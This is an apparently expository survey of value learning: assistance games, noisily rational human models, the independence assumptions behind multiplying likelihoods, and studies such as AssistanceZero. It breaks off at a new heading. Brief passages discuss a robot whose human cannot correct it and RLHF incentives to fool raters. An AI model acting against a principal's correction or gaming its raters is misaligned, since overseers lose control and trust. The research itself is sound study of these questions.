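# Independence assumptions in value learning with one principal and a fixed utility function

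## The standard model: one principal with one fixed, hidden utility function

Value learning is the study of how an AI system could infer what a person wants and then act on it. Researchers are interested in it because people are poor at writing objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to tip the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. A designer may avoid that sort of mistake by letting the system learn the objective from the person's behaviour and keeping it unsure of the objective while it learns.

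Most formal work starts from the same model. One person, the principal, has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome or course of events, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. An AI system, the assistant (many papers call it the robot or the agent), acts on the principal's behalf without knowing that function. The function exists before the assistant starts work and stays the same afterwards, whatever the assistant or anybody else does. This model combines several independence assumptions, and telling them apart takes some care because the usual versions make them all at once.

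### Rewards, utilities and decisions over time

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (complete descriptions of the situation at a moment), a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a) that scores a single step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

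U = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

That sum is the utility of the whole history, so reward is defined on steps and utility on histories. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as the aim of learning a utility function good enough for an AI to do better by people than they could do themselves. It says that the choice between reward and utility makes no material difference as long as either can depend on history. In a Markov decision process, however, reward depends only on the current step, so anything a person cares about that stretches over time, such as keeping a promise, has to be included in the description of the state.

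The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), measures how good the action is, including its later consequences. It is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on.

In value learning, the reward function R(s, a; θ) depends on a hidden parameter θ. This parameter can be a single number, such as the weight a person puts on speed relative to safety, or something much larger, such as the complete plan of a house.

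### Inferring θ from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour maximises. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to 1964 work on inverse optimal control, which recovered an objective from optimal behaviour, and traces its arrival in AI to Ng and Russell in 2000. People do not behave optimally, and even if they did, many different reward functions would fit the same behaviour.

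The Bayesian version deals with both troubles by working with probabilities. The assistant starts with a prior P(θ), a distribution over the parameters it considers possible, and after seeing data D it holds a posterior:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ)

The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of the observed behaviour if the principal had parameter θ, and the data do not supply it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that enough observation will reveal how the physical environment works, but will not determine a person's goal without an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. He calls the combination of possible parameters, prior and human policy a population model, and inferences about θ depend heavily on the human policy.

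The usual choice for it is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in a general form. Dropping their machinery for mapping human signals onto robot behaviour, the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options C is

P(c | θ) = exp(β · U(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′; θ)), with the sum running over every c′ in C.

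Under the formula, the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. The number β measures how reliably they do so. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who on average gets within some fixed distance of the best reward. They also show that it can model many kinds of behaviour as choices: a demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown, a comparison is a choice between two options, and switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on. For comparisons the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is the common form in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),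 the method developers use to tune chatbots on people's ratings.

For example, suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer tea to coffee or coffee to tea, in either case by one unit of utility, and β = 1. She picks tea with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, if she prefers it, and about 27% if she prefers coffee. Seeing her pick tea once raises the assistant's confidence that she prefers it from 50% to 73%, and seeing her pick it three times in a row raises it to 95%. With β = 3, one choice of tea is enough to reach 95%.

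The step from one cup to three multiplied the likelihoods together. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the same step out for demonstrations, with Q-values in the exponent:

P(D | θ) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b; θ)),

where the product runs over every observed pair of state and action and the sum over every available action b. Multiplying is legitimate only if the choices are independent of one another once θ is given. If the coffee machine was broken all week and the assistant does not know it, three cups of tea carry no more information than one, and that one carries none. The assumption is still routine: *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it in so many words, taking the expert's actions to be independent given the optimal Q-values.

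Choices alone cannot determine β, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The RLHF survey notes that estimating β requires calibrating against a known reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that setting β too high is especially harmful, because the learner then interprets mistakes as preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that standard practice nevertheless treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying it.

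### The assistance game

In IRL the person behaves as though nobody were watching and the learner only watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this a poor model of teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot does not show it where the spare beans are. They proposed instead a game between two players, the human H and the robot R, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Most later papers call it an assistance game. Its definition has these parts:

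- S, a set of world states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the principal and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, a set of possible "static reward parameters". Only the principal observes the actual one, θ.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a single reward function, whose value both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a joint distribution over the initial state and the parameter, which both players know. It serves as the assistant's prior.
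- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with one random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. The principal sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step, both players see the current state, act, receive the same reward, and observe each other's actions. The state then changes according to T. Each player's policy may depend on everything that player has observed so far.

From the start, the assistant has a fixed objective, which is to maximise the principal's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Learning the principal's preferences does not give the assistant those preferences. A robot that learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning should make coffee for the owner, not for itself.

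### Why a belief about θ is enough

Games between players with different information are hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about what the other may have seen and may think about it. The general cooperative problem is NEXP-complete, and the known algorithms for it take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistance game is much easier.

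The argument uses an imaginary coordinator who sees exactly what both players see, and so does not see θ. At each step the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the principal a table with an action for each possible θ. The principal looks up her θ and takes that action. Since θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not, such tables can reproduce any pair of policies the two could follow. The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. Its state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| states. The theorem is that for every pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same discounted sum of rewards.

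An older result about POMDPs finishes the job. An optimal policy need not remember the history of what happened, only the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given that history. The players can see s. What remains is the assistant's belief b about θ, which it updates after each action of the principal's by

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

There is therefore an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief. The assistant can summarize a thousand mornings of tea and coffee choices as one distribution over θ, and two assistants that reach the same distribution from different observations can follow the same optimal policy from then on.

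Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the main limits of the result. The principal would have to follow the coordinator's tables, and nobody can program a human to do so. The reduced problem is also still difficult, because the coordinator chooses among whole tables. With two actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 1,024 possible tables for the principal at each step. The construction also depends on there being only one private fact, which the principal learns once, at the start.

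A second reduction requires less of the principal. If we fix a model of how she behaves, finding the assistant's best response to it is also a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in what it describes as the first scalable solution of assistance games. Its assistant helps build houses in the computer game Minecraft, where θ is the plan of the house and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A simulated builder completed about 71% of the plan with 200 building actions when working alone, and about 80% with 158 actions when assisted. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. Each episode draws one plan and holds it fixed, so these experiments don't test whether the assistant can help a builder who changes her mind.

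### What made the model attractive

The principal and the assistant share one reward function, so the principal gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a toy problem about making paperclips and staples to show that a principal may do best to give up some immediate reward to convey more about θ.

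The same reasoning applies to asking questions. Suppose the right plan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the assistant is 60% sure which is right. Guessing has an expected value of 0.6. If asking a question settles the matter but lowers the payoff by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, which is better than guessing as long as the assistant is less than 90% sure. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which rewards single responses that raters like and so discourages clarifying questions. They add that an assistant scored by the true θ has nothing to gain from fooling the rater.

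People worried about powerful AI have been most interested in the assistant's deference to the principal. Hadfield-Menell shows that an assistant that is uncertain about the principal's utility function has a reason to seek her supervision. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the assistant's planned action has low utility.

Even when a robot is uncertain about θ and aims to serve it, how far it defers to the human depends on its model of her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, and the person wants the first. At one point the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, so when she places a block at the side, it treats that move as certain under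 the first shape and an even chance under the second. If its prior for the first shape was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, which is still below one half, so the robot builds the second shape. It also does so if she places the block on top. She therefore cannot stop it when b is below 1/3, even if it assumes that she is more rational. A robot that expects her to choose moves based on what it will infer from them treats the side block as a signal and becomes certain at once that she wants the first shape, so she can correct it.

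### Six independence assumptions

The standard model and the usual ways of fitting it to data involve six separate assumptions. In the formulas, t counts time steps, and do(·) means that someone sets an action from outside rather than just observing it.

1. Choices are evidence of θ alone. Given θ and the situation, each choice is a fresh draw, unaffected by earlier choices or by anything the model leaves out.
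   P(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, …, sₙ, θ) = P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

2. θ is constant and rewards add over time. The principal applies one standard throughout, and the worth of a history is the discounted sum of the worth of its steps.
   θₜ = θ for every t, and U = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

3. The assistant's actions do not affect θ. It can learn what the principal wants but cannot alter it.
   P(θ | do(aᴿ)) = P(θ)

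4. Other people are part of the environment. What they do enters through the transition rule, like the weather, and what they want (θⱼ for another person j) makes no difference to the principal's reward.
   R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ, θⱼ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

5. Pooled feedback comes from one θ. When m people supply the data, the learner treats them as one person answering m times as many questions.
   θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₘ = θ

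6. θ exists before the interaction. There is a fact about what the principal wants before anyone has acted, and she knows it.
   (s₀, θ) ~ P₀, drawn before the first action

Constancy and freedom from influence are the easiest of these assumptions to confuse. If θ never changes during the game, the assistant cannot change it, but θ can also change without the assistant's influence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has a new preference in every round, where nature fixes the whole sequence before play. It gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that secure, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight. Any shortfall from that level, averaged over the rounds, tends to zero as play continues. No efficient algorithm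 can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist well when each round's preference can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

### Definitions and human models

Four of the six assumptions are part of the definition of the assistance game. The parameters are static, and the score is a discounted sum. θ is drawn before anyone moves, and the transition rule takes in the assistant's action and returns a new world state but never a new θ, which makes learning in the game "uninfluenceable", as work on reward learning calls it. The game has only two players, so a third person can be represented only within S and T. Changing tastes could be included in the world state, but both players would then see them, and the assistant would have nothing left to infer about them.

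Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most alignment methods take preferences to be "static" and "asocial" (independent of other agents' preferences and of social norms). They think these assumptions are reasonable for brief interactions that can be separated from their social setting, but false in general.

The game's definition does not make the principal's choices independent given θ, because her policy may depend on the entire history. Independence enters when a researcher uses the Boltzmann model and multiplies the probabilities of her individual choices. The researcher can replace that model without changing the rest of the setup. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in Bayesian IRL, each model of the expert just results in a different likelihood function. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*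 (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes noisily optimal behaviour under stationary preferences as the "fundamental assumption" of preference learning, then considers a case that calls for a different model, in which a person is still finding out what she likes. She experiments at first and uses the results in later choices, so her choices are not independent draws from one distribution, even though the rewards behind them never change.

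Pooled feedback also enters through the human model, when an engineer collects comparisons from many raters and fits one reward function to all of them, using a likelihood that does not distinguish between raters. This issue does not arise in a game with one principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of principals with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

The assumption that θ exists is the hardest to notice, because the assistant's uncertainty appears to cover it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a prior over Θ expresses uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. It argues that if some of her values cannot be weighed on a common scale, there is no true function for the prior to converge on. One reply, in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that if we rank all possible sequences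 of actions and take the best, some utility function will make that sequence optimal. But this requires a complete ranking, and people who think values are incommensurable deny that one exists.

"Independence" has three meanings here. Two quantities are statistically independent when learning one gives no information about the other. They are causally independent when changing one does not change the other. Two goods are preferentially independent when a person's ranking of amounts of one does not depend on how much she has of the other. (The independence axiom of expected utility theory is a separate condition, on preferences between gambles.) Multiplying likelihoods requires statistical independence, and adding up rewards requires preferential independence between moments rather than goods. The claim that the assistant does not affect θ is about causal independence. The assistant's actions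 and θ are still statistically dependent whenever the assistant acts on what it has learned about θ. For example, an assistant that has learned that its principal prefers tea will make tea, so its actions are strong evidence of θ even though making the tea does not change θ.

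## Choices as independent evidence of a utility function

A researcher who scores each of the principal's choices with the Boltzmann formula and multiplies the scores makes three separate assumptions about her. In the formulas, b is the assistant's belief about θ, and C is the set of options she chooses from.

- Isolation: she acts as if nobody were watching, so the assistant's beliefs make no difference to what she does.
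  P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) = P(aᴴ | s, θ)

- Conditional independence: the first of the six assumptions above, which lets the likelihoods multiply.
  P(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, …, sₙ, θ) = P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, θ)

- Luce's condition: the odds between two options x and y do not depend on what else is on offer.
  P(x | C, θ) / P(y | C, θ) = P(x | {x, y}, θ) / P(y | {x, y}, θ) for every C that contains both

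The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the last condition, also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", in 1959. The three claims can fail separately. Someone who drinks tea out of habit in an empty house satisfies isolation but breaks conditional independence. A teacher who shows one example to each new pupil satisfies conditional independence but breaks isolation. A commuter with no audience and no habits can still break Luce's condition.

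### Acting alone and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine isolation with a two-move game. The principal first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot starts with a uniform prior for θ between 0 and 1 and sees only the principal's two items.

If she ignores the robot, she compares 2θ for two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) for two staples and 1 for one of each. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this infers from two paperclips that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Its best choice is the batch worth the most at that mean, so it makes 90 paperclips (worth 67.5, against 50 for the balanced batch). If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ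 is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose θ = 0.52. Making two paperclips earns her 1.04, and the robot's 90 earn another 46.8, for a total of 47.84. Making one of each earns her only 1, but the robot's balanced batch earns 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

For any θ, two paperclips lead to a total value of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and the mixed pair leads to 51. She should therefore make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, she should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. A robot that knows she does this has no reason to change its replies, because two paperclips now put its mean estimate of θ at about 0.78 and the mixed pair still puts it at 0.5. These two policies are therefore best responses to each other. The isolated expert's policy cannot be part of such a pair, because if the robot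 interprets her choices on the assumption that she acts alone, she does better by changing her policy. The average gain in this game is small (69.27 against 69), since only 11% of the possible values of θ fall between the two thresholds.

The same paper tests the idea on simulated people who steer a robot around a grid, with 500 random reward functions. The robot runs a standard IRL algorithm. In one illustrated example, the isolated expert heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little else, while the instructive demonstrator visits both good areas. Across the 500 reward functions, robots that learned from instructive demonstrations lost significantly less reward than those that learned from the expert. They did best when they expected a moderately rational person. If a robot expects perfect rationality, many reward functions predict the same path, and the person cannot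 show it which one is hers.

### Reading actions as lessons

A robot can also assume that the person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues her objective, and a robot literal if it assumes the person is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot (other papers call it pragmatic) assumes the person is pedagogic.

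Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute a version of this for their block-building case, in which two blocks remain to be placed, one by the person and one by the robot. The first shape needs both at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Model a person who acts alone.
2. Model a robot that learns from her on that assumption and responds with some noise.
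3. Model a person who anticipates that robot.
4. Build a robot that assumes the person in step 3.

With a prior of 0.3 for the first shape and a noise setting of β = 1 for the imagined robot in step 2, that robot answers a side block with another side block 46% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. A person who wants the second shape then expects 1.76 from opening on top and 1.08 from opening at the side, although the two moves are equally good if she works alone. A person who wants the first shape expects 0.92 from the side and −0.24 from the top, so each shape now has its own opening move. When the final robot sees a side block, the probability it assigns to the first shape rises from 0.3 to 0.66 if the person's own β is 2, to 0.93 if it is 5, and towards 1 as she approaches perfect rationality.

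Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game if every goal has its own opening moves and using them doesn't reduce the payoff. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclips game doesn't meet it because infinitely many values of θ share three moves. The imagined robot's noise also matters, because without it the two openings would again be worth the same to someone who wants the second shape.

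The pedagogic robot may misinterpret her moves if she isn't teaching. If she is fully rational but literal and wants the second shape, she opens at the side half the time, and the robot then infers that she wants the first. The table shows how often the pair build the shape she wants, assuming she wants the first shape 30% of the time.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
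| Pedagogic robot | 65% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game with a shared payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. So the outcome is worse when a robot treats a literal person as a teacher than when it treats a teacher as literal. This alone doesn't make the literal robot the better choice, because in the block example the pedagogic robot does better if more than one person in seven teaches.

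Their evidence from real people is less favourable to the pedagogic robot. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 online participants crossed grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or costly, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner who watched them went on to earn. The literal robot identified the reward function at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot in both groups, though its lead among those trying to teach was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who matched the model exactly, as the theory predicts.

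Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In a simulation with that mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways Milli and Dragan did not identify.

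Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pedagogic robot gives the person more control whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block example, it will build either shape for anyone who knows the right opening, but a literal robot with a low enough prior will not. This is a good argument for pedagogic robots when their owners have time to learn the robots' conventions, but a weaker one for a first encounter. They tested this on a computed example, without human participants.

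### Habits counted as evidence

Conditional independence matters most when an assistant watches someone for a long time. In the earlier example, the principal prefers either tea or coffee by one unit of utility, with β = 1. If the assistant treats ten cups of tea in a row as ten independent observations, it multiplies the odds by e ten times, to about 22,000 to 1, and becomes 99.995% sure that she prefers tea. If she decided once and then repeated that choice, the ten cups carry only as much information as one, and the assistant should be 73% sure.

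A person who prefers coffee picks tea on the first morning with probability 27%. So among coffee lovers who stick to their first choice, more than a quarter would end up with an assistant that is practically certain they want tea. Another month of observation would make the assistant more certain, and it would have no reason to ask them which they prefer.

Most habits are weaker than this. Suppose that each morning she repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise decides afresh. The probability of ten teas is then

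p · (0.9 + 0.1p)⁹

where p is 0.73 if she prefers tea and 0.27 if she prefers coffee. The first case is 4.2 times as likely as the second, which gives a posterior of 81%. Ten cups are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The assistant can only make this correction if it knows how habitual she is, and ten identical cups won't reveal that, because a strong habit and a strong preference produce the same run.

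A more general repair is to treat the person's whole way of behaving as a second hidden quantity. If π stands for her policy,

Let θ be the principal's utility function and a₁, …, aₙ the principal's choices in states s₁, …, sₙ. The choices are independent given the principal's policy π, so their probability given θ is a sum over policies: P(a₁, …, aₙ | s₁, …, sₙ, θ) = Σ_π P(π | θ) · π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ).

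Her choices are now independent given θ and π together, but not given θ alone. The assistant can learn about π from an early choice, which helps it predict later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) take this approach in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They put a prior over policies and update it while watching a person during a single episode. This lets the model learn her systematic mistakes, whereas a standard Boltzmann model treats every mistake as independent noise. Their method matched models trained by imitation at predicting human behaviour and supporting collaboration with people, while using far less data.

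### Odds that ignore the other options

The Boltzmann model satisfies Luce's condition by construction. *LESS is More* (2020) traces the model's use in robotics to Luce's theory, in which every option has a positive desirability v and a person picks it with probability v divided by the sum over all options. Setting v = exp(β · U) gives the Boltzmann formula. The odds between x and y are then exp(β · (U(x) − U(y))), which doesn't depend on any other option. Luce's condition makes learning much easier because it reduces a model of choice among M options from M! parameters to M utilities, as explained in *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of Machine Learning from Human Preferences (teaching material from Stanford).

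In the standard counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so she does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's condition keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally good, so the model predicts that she will choose each option a third of the time. But the bus's color doesn't matter to her, so she will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, which makes the odds between the car and the red bus 2 to 1. An assistant that fits the Boltzmann formula to her trips with β = 1 will infer that she prefers the car to either bus by ln 2, or about 0.69 units, even though she is indifferent.

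The same thing happens with robot paths, many of which are nearly identical. Suppose a person can go left by one path or right by any of ten similar ones, and she is equally likely to be indifferent between the sides or to prefer left by two units. If she goes left, the probability that she prefers left is 82% under the Boltzmann model, because the model has an indifferent person going right ten times out of eleven. If we count the ten paths as one option, the probability is 64%.

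*LESS is More* describes extensions of Luce's model that group similar options together. In one, the attribute rule, a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. With "car" and "bus" as the attributes, the rule predicts the commuter's actual behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac merge block placements that have equivalent effects before they apply the Boltzmann formula. Both methods require someone to decide in advance which options count as the same.

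Near-duplicate messages are common in language. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a person choosing among the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not make her less likely to choose "dog", yet current RLHF algorithms rely on preference models under which it would. The paper argues that this mismatch can create incentives to generate undesirable messages. When raters see only two messages at a time, no option is ever added, so their choices cannot test Luce's condition directly. They can still test the model's prediction that odds multiply across pairs. Under the model, a rater who picks A over B two times in three, and B over C two times in three, must pick A over C four times in five.

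Machine Learning from Human Preferences adds three examples from peer review. In the first, an exceptional paper makes another look mediocre, which breaks Luce's condition. In the other two, a reviewer tires of a topic after two similar papers, or becomes less tolerant as her workload grows. These are better seen as failures of conditional independence, because her history or state has changed rather than the menu. The chapter proposes subtracting a workload penalty from her utility. That penalty is the same for every paper, so it can explain why she declines more reviews but not why her ranking of two papers would change.

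### Preferences and the rule for acting on them

Each of these repairs replaces one model of the person with another that describes her behaviour better. A model that predicts better does not always infer better, however. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two possible values of θ, three possible behaviours and nine observations. One model gives the observed behaviour four times the likelihood that its rival does, but gives the nine true values of θ a joint probability of only 1/8, against 4/27 for the rival. (The paper prints a lower figure for the rival because of a slip in an exponent.)

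Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy π and her environment completely, and so predicts her behaviour perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns her reward function into behaviour, with p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

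At least three explanations fit the tea drinker's behavior equally well: she likes tea and is good at getting what she likes, she hates tea and is perfectly bad at getting what she likes, or she wants nothing and simply drinks tea. An assistant should bring her tea in the first case, keep it away from her in the second, and can do anything in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the assistant does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that it has not ruled out.

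The paper's main result is that a preference for simpler theories would not remove the second and third explanations, however contrived they seem. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair (p, R). Any such program can also produce π, and a few more instructions then produce the planner that always outputs π, along with a reward of zero. So this empty explanation is close to the simplest one available. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so "likes tea, competent" and "hates tea, anti-competent" are about equally complex.

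The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to record their actual biases in detail. This is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which the operations involved are short.

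Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation cannot supply them. People must share some of these beliefs, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, and they mention a promising first attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption, but it is too strong to allow for biases.

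Other replies look for more evidence. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the assistant chooses the circumstances in which the person acts. For example, it might decide which doors of a maze to unlock before she plans her route to a target that only she knows. This drops isolation, because her behaviour depends on the assistant's policy, but it doesn't require her to teach. Each new layout gives more information about the same reward function, and in the paper's experiments the assistant's estimate was much better than one from a fixed environment. But the paper assumes that she responds optimally or by the Boltzmann formula. Without such an assumption, the assistant could not distinguish her from someone with the opposite reward function and a reversed planner, who would take the same route through every maze.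 Asking her what she wants runs into the same difficulty if her answers are part of the behaviour to be explained. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Learning the human model when the goal is known

Giving people a goal and watching how they pursue it is a more practical way to get evidence about planners. The researcher then knows R and only has to learn p. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for AssistanceZero, their house-building assistant in Minecraft. They recorded five people over 18 episodes, with a transparent blueprint of the target house on the screen. In half the episodes, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

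They compared eight human models built in three ways. Two were trained only to earn reward, one of them as an approximation to the Boltzmann model. Three were trained to imitate the recordings. Three used a method called piKL, which searches ahead for rewarding actions but favours those to which the imitation model assigns high probability. The table shows both reward-trained models and the best predictor from each of the other two groups. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of real players building alone, so lower is better.

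| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-trained, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-trained models built much faster than people and predicted human behavior very poorly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models. The imitation models predicted human behavior well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model for their final assistant.

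These recordings also provide a test of conditional independence. The imitation models see both the state and the blueprint, so if each action were a fresh draw given those two, knowing the player's earlier actions would not improve prediction. It did, since cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 without the model's memory, and to 2.40 without the previous action in its input. One suggested reason is that players differ in skill, and memory lets the model infer what sort of player it is predicting. The evidence against isolation is weaker. The model trained on players with a helper predicted assisted play better than the model trained on solo players did (2.06 against 2.15), but the difference is small and comes from only five people.

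The assistant, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by using a neural network to guide its search over future moves. Such a search requires predicting what happens next and how much it is worth, and both depend on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to also predict, from the history so far, which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A standard reinforcement learning method without these predictions learned early that most of its blocks were wrong and nearly stopped building. The best version of that method built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

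Sixteen new people then tested the assistant. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others itself. The study did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single building moves.

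All 16 participants also worked from a blueprint the researchers had given them. Applying such a model to goals that people choose themselves requires the further assumption that they pursue those goals in the same way as assigned ones.

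## Utility that stays fixed and adds up over time

The second of the six assumptions is that a history is worth the discounted sum of its steps (additivity) and that θ never changes (constancy). Additivity fails for someone who enjoys pasta less if she had it yesterday, even if her tastes never change. A person might also value each day's drink on its own but want hot tea in winter and iced coffee in summer, which violates constancy. A robot that plans a month of meals relies on both claims, while one that hands over a single cup of coffee can ignore them.

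### Preferences between gambles

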